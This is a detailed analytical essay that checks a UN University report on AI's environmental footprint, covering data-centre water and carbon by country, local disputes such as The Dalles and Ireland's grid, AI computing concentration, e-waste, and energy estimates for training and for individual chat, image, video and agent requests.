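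The damage may also occur far from the host country. Britain's large land footprint probably comes mostly from bioenergy, and much of the wood that British power stations burn grew in the American South. Some of the land footprint of a data centre near London is therefore forest in states such as Louisiana and Mississippi.

The water figures are hard to check. Singapore gets about 95% of its electricity from natural gas, which consumes roughly 0.9 litres of water per kWh according to Mekonnen and colleagues. Yet even the lowest figure in the group, 66% below the world average, is about 3.4 litres per kWh. The UN scientists may have used higher values for fossil fuels, in which case hydropower accounts for less of their world average than the 2015 values suggest.

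### The same data centre in two countries

A data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would use 876 million kWh, though few run at full power all the time. American electricity emits about 346 grams of CO2e per kWh by the UN University's figures, so the data centre would emit about 303,000 tonnes a year in the United States. In Brazil, at 97 grams per kWh, it would emit about 85,000 tonnes.

Generating the electricity would consume more water in Brazil, about 25 billion litres compared with 3 to 5 billion in the United States. Choosing Brazil would avoid about 218,000 tonnes of CO2e but add at least 20 billion litres to the water footprint, though most of that water would evaporate from existing reservoirs anyway.

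Cooling uses less water. According to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*, Google's data centres used 1.15 litres per kWh in 2025, almost ten times Amazon's 0.12. Cooling the 100-megawatt data centre would take about 1 billion litres a year at Google's rate, or 105 million at Amazon's.

Location also affects which cooling system saves more water. Google says that cooling a data centre with water instead of air cuts its energy use by about 10% (Quartz, 2026). If the example used Google's average amount of cooling water, switching to air would save 1 billion litres on site but require about 97 GWh more electricity. In the United States, generating that electricity would consume 0.3 to 0.5 billion litres, so the switch would save water overall. In Brazil, it would consume 2.8 billion litres by the UN University's method, so the switch would increase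 the total water footprint.

### How much does location change the world totals?

Weighting the electricity by location gives a better estimate than using the world averages behind the headline totals. Aczel and colleagues rank host countries by their number of data centres, regardless of size, so the ranking can't supply those weights. It lists more than 4,000 sites in the United States and about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom. China has slightly fewer than either of those two, but it used about a quarter of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, far more than Germany.

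The International Energy Agency's 2025 projections are more useful for this. They imply that the United States will use about 45% of the 945 TWh in 2030 and China about 30%. The estimate below also makes these assumptions:

- American electricity consumes 4.5 litres per kWh, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for data centres.
- Brazil, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland together use 4% of the electricity, at 25 litres per kWh. The 4% is a guess.
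- Everywhere else has the world average of 9.86 litres. This is reasonable for China, which gets about the same share of its electricity from hydropower as the world does.

| Location | Electricity in 2030 | Water per kWh | Total water |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 425 TWh | 4.5 litres | 1.9 trillion litres |
| Brazil, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland | 38 TWh | 25 litres | 0.9 trillion litres |
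| Everywhere else | 482 TWh | 9.86 litres | 4.8 trillion litres |
| World | 945 TWh | 8.1 litres | 7.6 trillion litres |

The total is 18% below the UN University's 9.3 trillion litres and would meet the minimum needs of about 1.04 billion people instead of 1.3 billion. The two ends of the UN University's range for the United States give totals of 7.1 and 8.1 trillion litres, and doubling the 4% would add about 0.6 trillion. All these estimates keep the institute's large allowance for reservoirs, which adds more uncertainty than location does.

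Location matters more for AI alone than for data centres in general, because AI chips are more concentrated in the United States. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If 72% of AI's projected 378 TWh is used in the United States and the rest has the average water footprint, AI's total falls from 3.7 to about 2.3 trillion litres. This is a rougher estimate, since computing power is not the same as electricity use and the shares could change by 2030.

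The carbon total hardly changes, because the cleaner American grid and the dirtier Chinese one nearly offset each other. If data centres used 45% of their electricity in the United States, 30% in China and the rest on grids with world-average emissions, they would emit about 392 million tonnes in 2030 instead of 399 million. For AI alone, Epoch AI's shares give about 142 million tonnes instead of 158 million.

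National averages also hide differences within countries. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, are beside the Columbia River, in a region with a lot of hydropower, so their electricity probably has a much larger water footprint and a smaller carbon footprint than the American average.

### How much water do the disputed data centres use?

In the press release on UNRIC's website, the institute says its local cases show how AI services used around the world "create intense local pressures". But the cases differ a lot in how well they support this. This table separates permits, plans and forecasts from actual use, in litres per year:

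| Data centre | Permit, plan or forecast | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Mesa, Arizona | 5.5 billion (permit) | no site figure in the report |
| Google, The Dalles, Oregon | a guaranteed supply for two new buildings | about 1.4 billion (2024) |
| Microsoft, Middenmeer, Netherlands | 12–20 million (forecast) | 84 million (2021) |
| Google, near Montevideo, Uruguay | about 2.8 billion (original plan) | none during the 2023 drought |
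| Several companies, Querétaro, Mexico | no figure in the report | no figure in the report |

#### Mesa

Aczel and colleagues calculate that the water in Google's Mesa permit could meet the basic needs of 753,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa. The figure is correct for the permitted volume, but it is a poor guide to how much water the data centre consumes. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 billion litres) of water worldwide in 2025. Mesa alone would account for 13% of that total if it used its full allowance.

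This is unlikely, because Google announced in 2023 that it would cool the Mesa site with air. Google says it uses air cooling or recycled water where the local water source is at high risk. It also says the Mesa data centre was running on 86% clean electricity in June 2026. Mesa and neighbouring cities have capped industrial water use, according to Quartz.

Google's total water consumption rose by 34% in 2025, mostly because of data centres, and its electricity use rose by 37%. A low figure for Mesa would not mean the company is using less water elsewhere.

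#### The Dalles

The Dalles is the best-documented of the American cases. *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026), a report by Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, found that Google's three local sites used about a million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day in 2024, a third of the city's water. Google added a building in 2025 and planned to finish another in 2026. Sierra Club's *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town’s Water* puts Google's share at 40%, but the Sierra Club is a campaign group and attributes the figure only to "recent reports".

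The city wants 150 acres of the Mount Hood National Forest to enlarge its reservoir. The House of Representatives passed a bill to transfer the land in December 2025, and the Senate had not voted when the FHS Post, a student newspaper, covered it in 2026. The mayor, Richard Mays, told OPB that Google was "really not a factor" and that the city would have expanded the reservoir anyway. But the city's 2024 water plan allows for at least another million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user, the same amount Google already uses. This makes the mayor's denial harder to accept, though the plan doesn't show that Google is that user.

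In two 2021 agreements, Google secured water for two new buildings and agreed in return to give the city about $28.5 million of water infrastructure, as OPB (2026) explained after the mayor disputed its reporting. Residents could not easily judge whether this was a good deal, because the city sued that October to keep Google's water use secret. The city settled a year later and now releases the records routinely, according to WaterWatch's *Trust Issues Rise to the Surface in The Dalles Water Dispute*, but some residents still distrust it.

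#### Middenmeer, Montevideo and Querétaro

Microsoft's water use at Middenmeer in 2021 was far above the forecasts, but only about 6% of Google's use in The Dalles. The figure became public in the summer of 2022, during a severe Dutch drought that Aczel and colleagues wrongly date to 2021. The Dutch government has since limited the largest new data centres to two municipalities, one of which includes Middenmeer.

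In Uruguay, a 2023 drought made Montevideo's tap water salty while Google was planning a nearby data centre that would have used 7.6 million litres of water a day. People were understandably angry, but Google had not yet built the data centre, so it can't have contributed to the shortage. Google later redesigned it to use air cooling and began construction in 2024. The case is good evidence that a drought can turn people against a data centre and that protests can change a design. It is not evidence that a data centre depleted a city's water, though the press release includes it among the cases of local pressure.

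Google made a similar choice in Sweden. It broke ground in June 2026 on an air-cooled data centre in Horndal, where residents had worried years earlier about a nearby lake, according to PPC Land.

For Querétaro, which has become Mexico's main data centre hub, Aczel and colleagues offer a satellite image of a shrunken reservoir from February 2026. They write that growing data centres are drawing on limited water for cooling and electricity, but don't say how much water the centres use. February is in the middle of the region's dry season, so one image can't show whether the decline is lasting or seasonal, or how much water data centres took. The problem may be serious, but establishing that would require water meter readings and some account of who else uses the water.

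Co-author Mir Matin says in the release that data centres and severe water stress tend to coincide "in some instances". The examples are consistent with this cautious claim, but the report maps data centres and the water footprint of electricity, not water stress, so readers can't tell how common the overlap is.

### Ireland's electricity grid

Ireland is the strongest of the local cases. Data centres there used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households combined and up from 5% in 2015. These figures come from meters, so the doubts about permits and reservoirs don't apply. Ireland's Central Statistics Office has since reported that the share rose to 22% in 2024.

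The same data centres used less than 2% of the electricity consumed by data centres worldwide. A small share of global demand can therefore be a national problem for a small country, particularly when most of it is around one city. The grid operator, EirGrid, stopped approving new connections in the Dublin area because it was running short of capacity.

Aczel and colleagues write that this pause will last until 2028, and the press release repeats it. The claim was already out of date in June 2026, because the Irish energy regulator had adopted a policy in December 2025 that allows new data centres to connect if they provide enough generating or storage capacity of their own.

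### Is 90% of AI computing in two countries?

The UN scientists also raise concerns about fairness to countries with hardly any data centres. They write that only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, that over 90% of these facilities are in the United States and China, and that more than 150 countries have none. Countries without them must rent computing power from abroad, and some also supply the minerals and receive the waste.

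Aczel and colleagues misreport the 90% figure. They cite a June 2025 New York Times story, which the NZ Herald republished. The Times reported that American and Chinese companies *operate* more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. Many of those data centres are in other countries.

The story drew on a census of nine large cloud companies by Oxford University researchers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found 132 clusters of AI-equipped data centres in 33 countries (the newspaper counted 32). There were 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. The United States and China therefore hosted 36% of the clusters, but American companies ran 87 of them and Chinese companies 39, or 95% in all.

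Counting clusters understates American dominance because a small cluster in Johannesburg counts as much as a huge one in Virginia. The UN scientists' claim is closer to the truth when the measure is computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 75% of the performance of AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, although its data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. Epoch AI's more recent figures add up to about 82%. China's share is less certain than the American share because smuggled chips may make up around a third of China's computing power.

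Ownership is even more one-sided. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. A country can therefore host data centres and supply their electricity and water without controlling them or receiving much of the profit.

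Countries without AI data centres have other problems. The New York Times reporters described a Kenyan start-up, Qhala, that is building a language model for African languages on computers outside Africa. Its staff do most of their work in the morning, when Americans are asleep and the connection is faster. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist in Argentina, said his best students regularly leave for places with better equipment. According to the census, Brazil was the only country in South America with public cloud computing for AI, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The census left out smaller local providers and companies' private facilities, so some other countries may have AI computing that it didn't count.

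These problems are different from the environmental ones, and solving them could make the environmental ones worse. If most AI computing is in the United States and China, so are most of the new power lines, gas plants and cooling towers. People in Kenya can use a chatbot without living beside the data centre that runs it. If Kenya gets its own data centres, it will gain faster and more independent computing, but it will also have to supply them with electricity and water. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that countries with little digital infrastructure suffer few local impacts from running AI, but they don't discuss how those countries should weigh the benefits of hosting data centres against the extra burden.

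### What do mines and electronic waste add?

The argument that poor countries bear AI's harms rests mainly on mining and waste. AI hardware and the buildings that house it contain lithium, cobalt, rare earths, copper and gallium. Aczel and colleagues show miners digging copper by hand in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and write that people there work in unsafe conditions and receive little of the profit.

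The only study of mining damage cited in the UN University report is about lithium in northern Argentina, and most lithium goes into batteries for electric vehicles. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report estimated that data centres in 2030 could need about 2% as much copper as the world uses now, a little over 3% as much of the rare earths and 11% as much gallium. AI therefore contributes only slightly to the harm from copper mining, but it could matter a good deal for gallium.

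China produces nearly all refined gallium and is also one of the two countries with the most AI computing. Congo is therefore a better example than China of a poor country supplying rich ones. Even in China, though, people who live near a refinery seldom profit from AI.

The UN University cites no source for its estimate of 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year, but the number matches the highest annual figure from *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Peng Wang and other researchers in Nature Computational Science. The paper estimated that generative AI, which produces text and images, would create between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of waste in total from 2020 to 2030. Cosmos' *AI has a looming e-waste problem* gives the annual figures behind this total, which rise from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to as much as 2.5 million in 2030.

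The 2.5 million tonne estimate is for the scenario in which people adopt AI fastest, according to Green Career. About half of that scenario's total waste would come in the final year, so the result depends heavily on how quickly companies buy and replace servers just before 2030. Asaf Tzachor, a co-author of the study, told Frontline that the estimate also rests on the assumption that nobody takes measures to reduce the waste. Wang and his co-authors found that reusing and recycling equipment could cut it by 16 to 86%.

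Aczel and colleagues write "could" and "up to", but leave out the scenario and the low end of the range. People worldwide threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, and the UN's monitoring report projects 82 million in 2030. Even the highest estimate for AI would be about 3% of the 2030 total.

Electronic waste can contain lead, mercury and cadmium, so even a small share can do serious harm if people burn it or take it apart without protection. In the press release, the institute says that low-income economies process much of AI's waste. The head of the environmental group Earth5R also warned DW about damage to health and the environment when rich countries export their waste. But neither the report nor the release traces servers from data centres to unsafe dumps. The photograph of a worker in Guiyu, China, isn't evidence of this either, because China banned imports of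 electronic waste in 2018 and the authorities had by then moved Guiyu's workshops into an industrial park. Large companies resell or recycle many of their old servers, and their contracts would show where the rest goes.

### What do host communities gain?

Aczel and colleagues mention jobs and tax revenue as benefits for countries that host data centres, but give no amounts. The best figures come from Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. In 2024 the state legislature's auditors reported that a typical data centre building employs about 50 people full time. That is very few for a building that may use as much electricity as a small city. Construction can need around 1,500 workers at its peak, but only for a year or two.

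Tax revenue is a better argument for hosting data centres. The auditors found that they provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five Virginian localities with established data centre industries. The highest share was in Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn. Its schools and roads benefit a great deal, and the revenue lets the county charge homeowners lower property taxes. But Virginia also gave up $928 million in sales tax in the 2023 financial year through an exemption for data centres, so taxpayers in the rest of the state helped to pay for the industry.

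The benefits therefore depend on the terms each place negotiates. A town may do well out of a data centre if it gets a water system and large tax payments on time, but it may not if it offers long tax holidays and keeps the company's water use secret. That secrecy also makes it hard for residents to tell whether the deal is good for them.

Most Americans don't seem persuaded by the benefits. According to Quartz, a Gallup survey found that more than 70% opposed having a data centre built near them. About half cited the effect on environmental resources, but only one in five mentioned water, which fits Sameer Shah's argument in Water Alternatives that saving water won't end the opposition. Other environmental concerns, such as electricity, also matter to many of them.

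Local taxes also go only to the place that levies them. Loudoun County collects revenue from its data centres, but the power stations that supply them may be in other counties or states. People there can get more air pollution or a new gas plant, but no share of the data centres' taxes.

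## How much energy does one model or one request use?

The worldwide totals are based on counts of servers, so they can't show what the servers were doing. Aczel and colleagues also give figures for the energy used to train one model or answer one request. Some of these figures come from measurements and others from calculations about equipment that companies have never fully described. The GPT-5 figure is close to a guess.

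### How much electricity does training take?

Most training figures come from a short multiplication:

energy = chips × hours × power per chip × overhead

Developers sometimes publish the first two as chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They rarely publish the rest. These are the UN scientists' figures, in gigawatt-hours (GWh):

| Model | Electricity for training | Basis |
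|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.287 GWh | outside calculation |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 50–70 GWh | outside estimate |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100 GWh | extrapolation |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | about 21 GWh | Meta's chip-hours |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 2.5 GWh | apparently OpenAI's chip-hours |

The GPT-3 figure is the best documented. Aczel and colleagues took it from *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025), which cites a 2021 paper by David Patterson and colleagues. Patterson's team calculated that 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, drawing 330 watts each, ran for 14.8 days. With 10% added for overhead, that comes to 1.29 GWh. The UN scientists say the training took 34 days, an error that doesn't affect the energy figure. That number probably comes from another paper, in which Deepak Narayanan and colleagues calculated how long GPT-3 would take to train on 1,024 newer chips.

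OpenAI has never disclosed how much electricity it used to train GPT-4. Reports in 2023 suggested it used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A server with eight of these chips draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so running the servers at full power throughout would have used 49 to 55 GWh, with 12% added for overhead. This fits the bottom of the UN scientists' range, but it relies on leaked details and assumes constant full power. Aczel and colleagues base their footprints on 60 GWh, which gives 25,000 tonnes of CO2e and almost 600 million litres of water.

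The UN University report says no data on GPT-5's training are available and estimates that it used about 100 GWh by "scaling up from GPT-3 and GPT-4", but doesn't explain the scaling. Training energy rose about 47-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and another jump of that size would give around 2,800 GWh. Training energy may not have kept rising, since Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

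Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 700 watts per chip, this comes to 21.6 GWh, excluding the rest of each server and the cooling. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Counting whole servers at full power and adding 12% for overhead, as in the GPT-4 calculation above, gives about 44 GWh. Aczel and colleagues say Llama's footprint was about a third of GPT-4's, but they seem to be comparing chips alone with whole servers.

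They also praise OpenAI for reporting the energy used to train gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. The model card, the developer's description of the model, gives 2.1 million H100-hours but no energy figure. The 2.5 GWh figure must therefore be someone's calculation, but it is reasonable. The H100 chips alone would have used about 1.5 GWh at their maximum power, and whole servers about 2.7 GWh.

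Training newer models can take much more energy. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 310 GWh to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That is three times the UN scientists' figure for GPT-5, and about as much as they estimate for a year of AI image generation worldwide.

Training figures usually cover only the final run. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model, about 91% less than Llama, but said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Developers may train many smaller models to decide how to build the one they release, so the final run can account for a small part of the electricity they use for development.

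### Does running the models take 80 to 90% of the energy?

Aczel and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of AI's total energy use to inference, citing Jegham and colleagues. But Jegham and colleagues claim only that inference can account for "up to 90%" of the energy one model uses over its lifetime. They didn't measure this share but cite CodeCarbon, a program for tracking the emissions of computing, and a 2023 paper by Radosvet Desislavov and colleagues. What appears to be an earlier version of that paper, *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021), describes inference as the larger user of computing and energy and notes that fewer researchers have studied it.

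The range predates ChatGPT. In 2019, Nvidia put inference at 80 to 90% of machine-learning work, and Amazon put it at 90% of the demand in its cloud, according to a 2021 account by Patterson's team.

Technology companies have reported lower shares for inference. Google found that inference took about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Meta's researchers reported in 2022 that the company devoted 70% of its AI power capacity to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, only about $2 billion of it on running models for users. Spending is an imperfect guide to energy use, but this split is hard to reconcile with an inference share of 80 to 90%.

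The range is plausible for one very popular model. By the UN scientists' figures, ChatGPT's text prompts use 383 GWh a year and training GPT-4 took about 60 GWh, so inference would account for 86% of the two combined after one year. Inference's share is probably lower across the industry, perhaps 60 to 70%, because companies also run experiments and train models that few people use. The growing use of AI agents may since have raised that share.

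### Where do the figures for text and images come from?

The UN scientists' figures for single requests cover an enormous range:

| Request | Electricity | How researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a text, as a spam filter does | 0.002 Wh | measured |
| Writing about ten tokens | 0.047 Wh | measured |
| Chat reply of about 300 tokens | 0.42 Wh | calculated |
| One image | 2.9 Wh | measured |
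| Five-second video | 90 or 415 Wh | measured |

A token is a word or part of a word, so 300 tokens are roughly 225 English words.

The values for sorting texts, writing very short texts and making images come from *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), by Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell. They ran 88 models that anyone can download on Nvidia A100 chips, covering ten kinds of task. They gave each model 1,000 inputs and recorded the electricity used by the A100s, the main processor and the memory. The values are averages over many models. The least efficient image generator used about 11.5 Wh per image, four times the average for image generators.

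In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) adjusted 134 published estimates so that they all cover the whole server plus cooling and other overheads. Generating a typical image took an estimated 1.2 Wh, with a range of 0.63 to 13 Wh. The UN University report's figure of 2.9 Wh is therefore reasonable for an older model but probably too high for an efficient new one.

Aczel and colleagues say that an image takes 60 times as much energy as "a short text answer" of only ten tokens, or about seven words. An image takes about seven times as much energy as their 0.42 Wh chat reply, which is a more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot for a picture.

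Jegham and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's servers, so they estimated the 0.42 Wh figure from data on how quickly GPT-4o responded and assumptions about the hardware. They assumed that the model ran on eight-chip H100 or H200 servers and that each server handled eight requests at a time. On these assumptions, each request's share of the server's power is about 0.65 kilowatts, so a two-second answer uses 0.36 Wh, or about 0.4 Wh with 12% added for overhead.

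The estimate depends heavily on how many requests the server handles at once. If it handled 16 at the same speed and power, the estimate would halve. The chip also affects the result. GPT-4o mini is smaller than GPT-4o, but its estimate was also 0.42 Wh because the researchers inferred from its slow responses that OpenAI was running it on older chips.

GPT-4o is also out of date as a stand-in for ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced it as the default model in August 2025, ten months before the UN scientists published their report.

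### Why does video take so much energy?

The video figures come from *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025). The researchers tested seven downloadable models on a single H100 chip, using 50 prompts per model and measuring five runs of each. Energy use per clip ranged from 0.14 Wh (16 small frames from AnimateDiff) to 415 Wh (81 frames from the larger version of WAN2.1). The most demanding clip used the chip for 31 minutes.

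The 415 Wh and 90 Wh clips both have 81 frames at 720 × 1,280 pixels and last 5.4 seconds, although Aczel and colleagues describe the 415 Wh clip as long and treat clips of 90 Wh as "relatively efficient". The 415 Wh clip came from the larger version of WAN2.1, which has 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the 90 Wh clip came from the smaller version, which has 1.3 billion. The smaller version still used more energy than five of the other six models. A model called LTX-Video used 3.7 Wh to make a five-second clip at lower resolution.

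These models start with random noise and turn it into a video over many steps, usually about 50. They first divide the video into small patches that extend over both space and time. In WAN2.1, the number of patches is:

patches = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

An 81-frame clip at 720 × 1,280 pixels has about 76,500 patches. At each step, the model compares every patch with every other, so that a ball leaving one patch arrives in the right place in the next frame. That takes 76,500 × 76,500, or almost 6 billion, comparisons in each of the model's layers. Halving the number of patches would cut the comparisons to a quarter, which is why energy grows with the square of the number of pixels or frames. Energy grows only in proportion to the number of steps, because each step repeats the same work.

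The UN scientists use this rule to show how much energy lower settings would save. Halving the number of frames divides the energy by 4. Halving both height and width leaves a quarter of the pixels and divides the energy by 16. Making both changes divides it by 64, and halving the number of steps as well brings the total reduction to a factor of 128, a saving of 99.2%.

The square rule slightly exaggerates the savings, because the model also does work on each patch separately. In Delavande and colleagues' formulas for the smaller version of WAN2.1, the work in each layer is roughly proportional to *n*² + 14,850*n*, where *n* is the number of patches. The square makes up 84% of this for the full clip, but only about 40% after halving the height, width and frames. Including both terms gives smaller savings:

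| Settings halved | Energy by the square rule | Energy with both terms |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 1/4 | about 1/3 |
| Height and width | 1/16 | about 1/11 |
| Height, width and frames | 1/64 | about 1/28 |
| Height, width, frames and steps | 1/128 | about 1/57 |

The 90 Wh clip would therefore need about 1.6 Wh on the lowest settings instead of 0.7 Wh. That still saves more than 98%, so the UN scientists' advice holds, although the clip would be small and jerky.

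The measurements may not reflect commercial services. Delavande and colleagues used the public code for WAN2.1, which lacks two improvements that the model's developers describe. Reusing earlier calculations could make the model up to 1.62 times as efficient, and using less precise numbers could make it about 1.27 times as fast. Together, these improvements might halve the 415 Wh. According to Bahi, no company has published measurements for its leading commercial video model.

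### Do other estimates of a chat reply agree?

Several groups have estimated the electricity behind an ordinary reply from a leading chatbot, and their results are close:

| Source | Electricity per prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google, for Gemini | 0.24 Wh | measured in its data centres |
| Epoch AI, for GPT-4o | 0.30 Wh | calculated from the model's likely size |
| Microsoft researchers | 0.31 Wh | simulated for large models |
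| OpenAI's chief executive, for ChatGPT | 0.34 Wh | stated without a method |
| Jegham and colleagues, for GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | calculated from response speed |

The highest estimate is only 1.8 times the lowest, so an ordinary chat reply in 2025 probably used a few tenths of a watt-hour. The UN scientists call their estimate of 0.42 Wh "conservative", but it is at the top of this group.

Google's figure has the strongest basis. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power drawn by the machines that ran the Gemini app and divided the energy by the number of prompts. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of the 0.24 Wh per prompt, processors and memory used 0.06, and idle backup machines and data centre overhead used 0.02 each. If they had counted only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres, the result would have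 been 0.10 Wh. Researchers who count different equipment can therefore get very different results for the same prompt.

Google's published figure for its Gemini app is an unusual kind of median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each of the app's models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They chose this method because a small number of very demanding prompts would have raised the mean. The median is suitable for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts underestimates total energy use. The figure covers only text prompts and excludes training, outside networks and users' devices.

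In the Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 combinations of answer length, server power and overhead for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median was 0.31 Wh per prompt, and half of the results were between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They estimated that answering a billion such prompts a day would take 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each. Part of the gap between this average and the median is a 31% allowance for spare machines, networking and uneven demand. The rest comes from long answers, which raise the mean.

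Oviedo and colleagues also explain why some earlier estimates were so high. Many researchers ran one request at a time, which leaves the chip mostly idle. Commercial services process many requests together, so the chip's power use is divided among them. For Llama 3.1 70B, a test with single requests gave about 1 Wh per prompt after adjustment for newer settings, while a benchmark simulating a busy service gave 0.04 Wh.

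*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) runs a model under many settings, measures the time and energy each one takes, and looks for the most efficient setting that still responds quickly enough. It measured 0.21 Wh for an answer of about 370 tokens from Llama 3.1 405B. That figure covers only the AI chips, so the total would be higher, perhaps 0.36 Wh using Google's ratio of chip energy to all other energy.

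The Microsoft and Google researchers all work for companies that sell AI services, so their results could be self-serving, but independent researchers get similar ones. The agreement covers only ordinary text replies, which are becoming a smaller part of what AI does.

### How do reasoning and agents change a request?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, often without showing it to the user. Since a model produces its tokens one after another, a longer chain takes more time and energy. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median output length from 300 to 5,000 tokens, the median energy rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. If one prompt in ten led to output this long, the electricity needed for a billion prompts a day would more than double, from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh.

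Other estimates vary widely. Jegham and colleagues calculated 7 Wh for a short prompt to OpenAI's o3 and 39 Wh for a long one. Bahi's typical value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. But nine of the ten estimates behind that value come from Jegham and colleagues, so it does little to check their figures independently.

Agents increase the energy used per request even more because they work through a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing a program and running tests. At each step, the model needs everything that has happened so far. The server can save most of its earlier calculations in a cache, but reading them back still takes energy. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of coding agents, cached text made up 94.8% of all tokens.

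The software developer Simon Couch estimated that a million tokens take 39 Wh to read from a cache, 390 Wh to read for the first time and 1,950 Wh to write. With these values, a step in which an agent reads 70,000 tokens, 95% of them from the cache, and writes 500 takes about 5 Wh. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) derives much higher values from an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a long GPT-5 prompt and the prices that companies charge for tokens. With those values, the same step takes about 23 Wh. A step of this size would use as much electricity as roughly 12 to 55 chat replies, and a task may take dozens of steps.

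Bahi's values are 150 Wh for a whole task, with a range of 60 to 290, and about 2,150 Wh for a developer's full day of work with coding agents. These are the least certain values in the database because they come from two people's records of their own use, and no company has disclosed how much energy it takes to read from a cache. The records can also miss a lot of work. When an agent hands part of its task to other agents, the main log may show only their last step, and *Re-Reading Is Not Free* found that this understated those agents' tokens tenfold.

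*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) directly measured the energy a whole server used while running a coding agent on SWE-bench, a test made up of real software bugs. One task took about 830 Wh, compared with 87 Wh for a problem from a difficult mathematics competition. But the server was running a single agent with no other requests, and it used about 63 times as much energy per token written as a busy server answering ordinary requests. A commercial service would probably use far less than 830 Wh per task.

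Agents' failed attempts also use electricity. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), the model Mistral Small 24B finished every task but got only 76% right, so the energy used per correct result was about 31% higher than the energy used per finished task.

Using these values, Bahi calculated that a billion people each sending 20 short prompts a day would use about 2.5 TWh a year. If each also gave an agent ten tasks a day, the total would be about 550 TWh, nearly as much as Gartner expects all data centres to use in 2026. This is an illustration, since most people use agents far less than that. But it shows why an estimate based on ordinary chat, such as the UN scientists' 383 GWh, can quickly become too low.

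### Do the requests add up to AI's total?

Aczel and colleagues scale up four kinds of use to a whole year. For video, the table shows the more demanding of their two scenarios:

| Use | Assumption | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT text | 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.42 Wh | 0.38 TWh |
| Images | 300 million a day at 2.9 Wh | 0.32 TWh |
| Video | 20 million clips a day at 90 Wh and 5 million at 415 Wh | 1.4 TWh |
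| AI search | 5 trillion searches a year at 3 Wh | 15 TWh |
| Total | | about 17 TWh |

ChatGPT's text prompts account for only 0.4% of the 93 TWh that the UN scientists attribute to AI in 2025. The four uses together account for 18%, but most of that comes from a search scenario that assumes 3 Wh per search, which is hard to believe. That is ten times Google's 2009 figure for an ordinary search and close to Alex de Vries-Gao's 2023 estimate for ChatGPT, which later researchers consider far too high. Aczel and colleagues themselves cite recent values of 0.05 to 0.3 Wh for a standard text query. At 0.3 Wh, AI search would use 1.5 TWh, and the four uses would total 3.6 TWh, or about 4% of AI's electricity.

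The volumes are also uncertain. The 300 million images a day is an assumption, almost nine times an estimate of 34 million for 2023, and the 25 million video clips a day is a scenario for the near future. The sum therefore mixes current and possible future use, yet still accounts for less than half of the 93 TWh. The real gap is larger because the 93 TWh excludes cooling, while the 0.42 Wh includes it.

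Other chatbots can't explain the gap by themselves. Even if they handled nine times as many prompts as ChatGPT, ordinary text chat would use less than 4 TWh. Longer answers would explain more of it. If one prompt in ten is long, Oviedo and colleagues' method gives about 1.6 TWh for ChatGPT alone, four times the UN scientists' figure.

Training and experiments could use a good deal of the 93 TWh. If inference took 80 to 90%, they would use the remaining 9 to 19 TWh, enough to train GPT-4 about 155 to 310 times. If inference took 60%, as Google found for its own systems, they would use 37 TWh.

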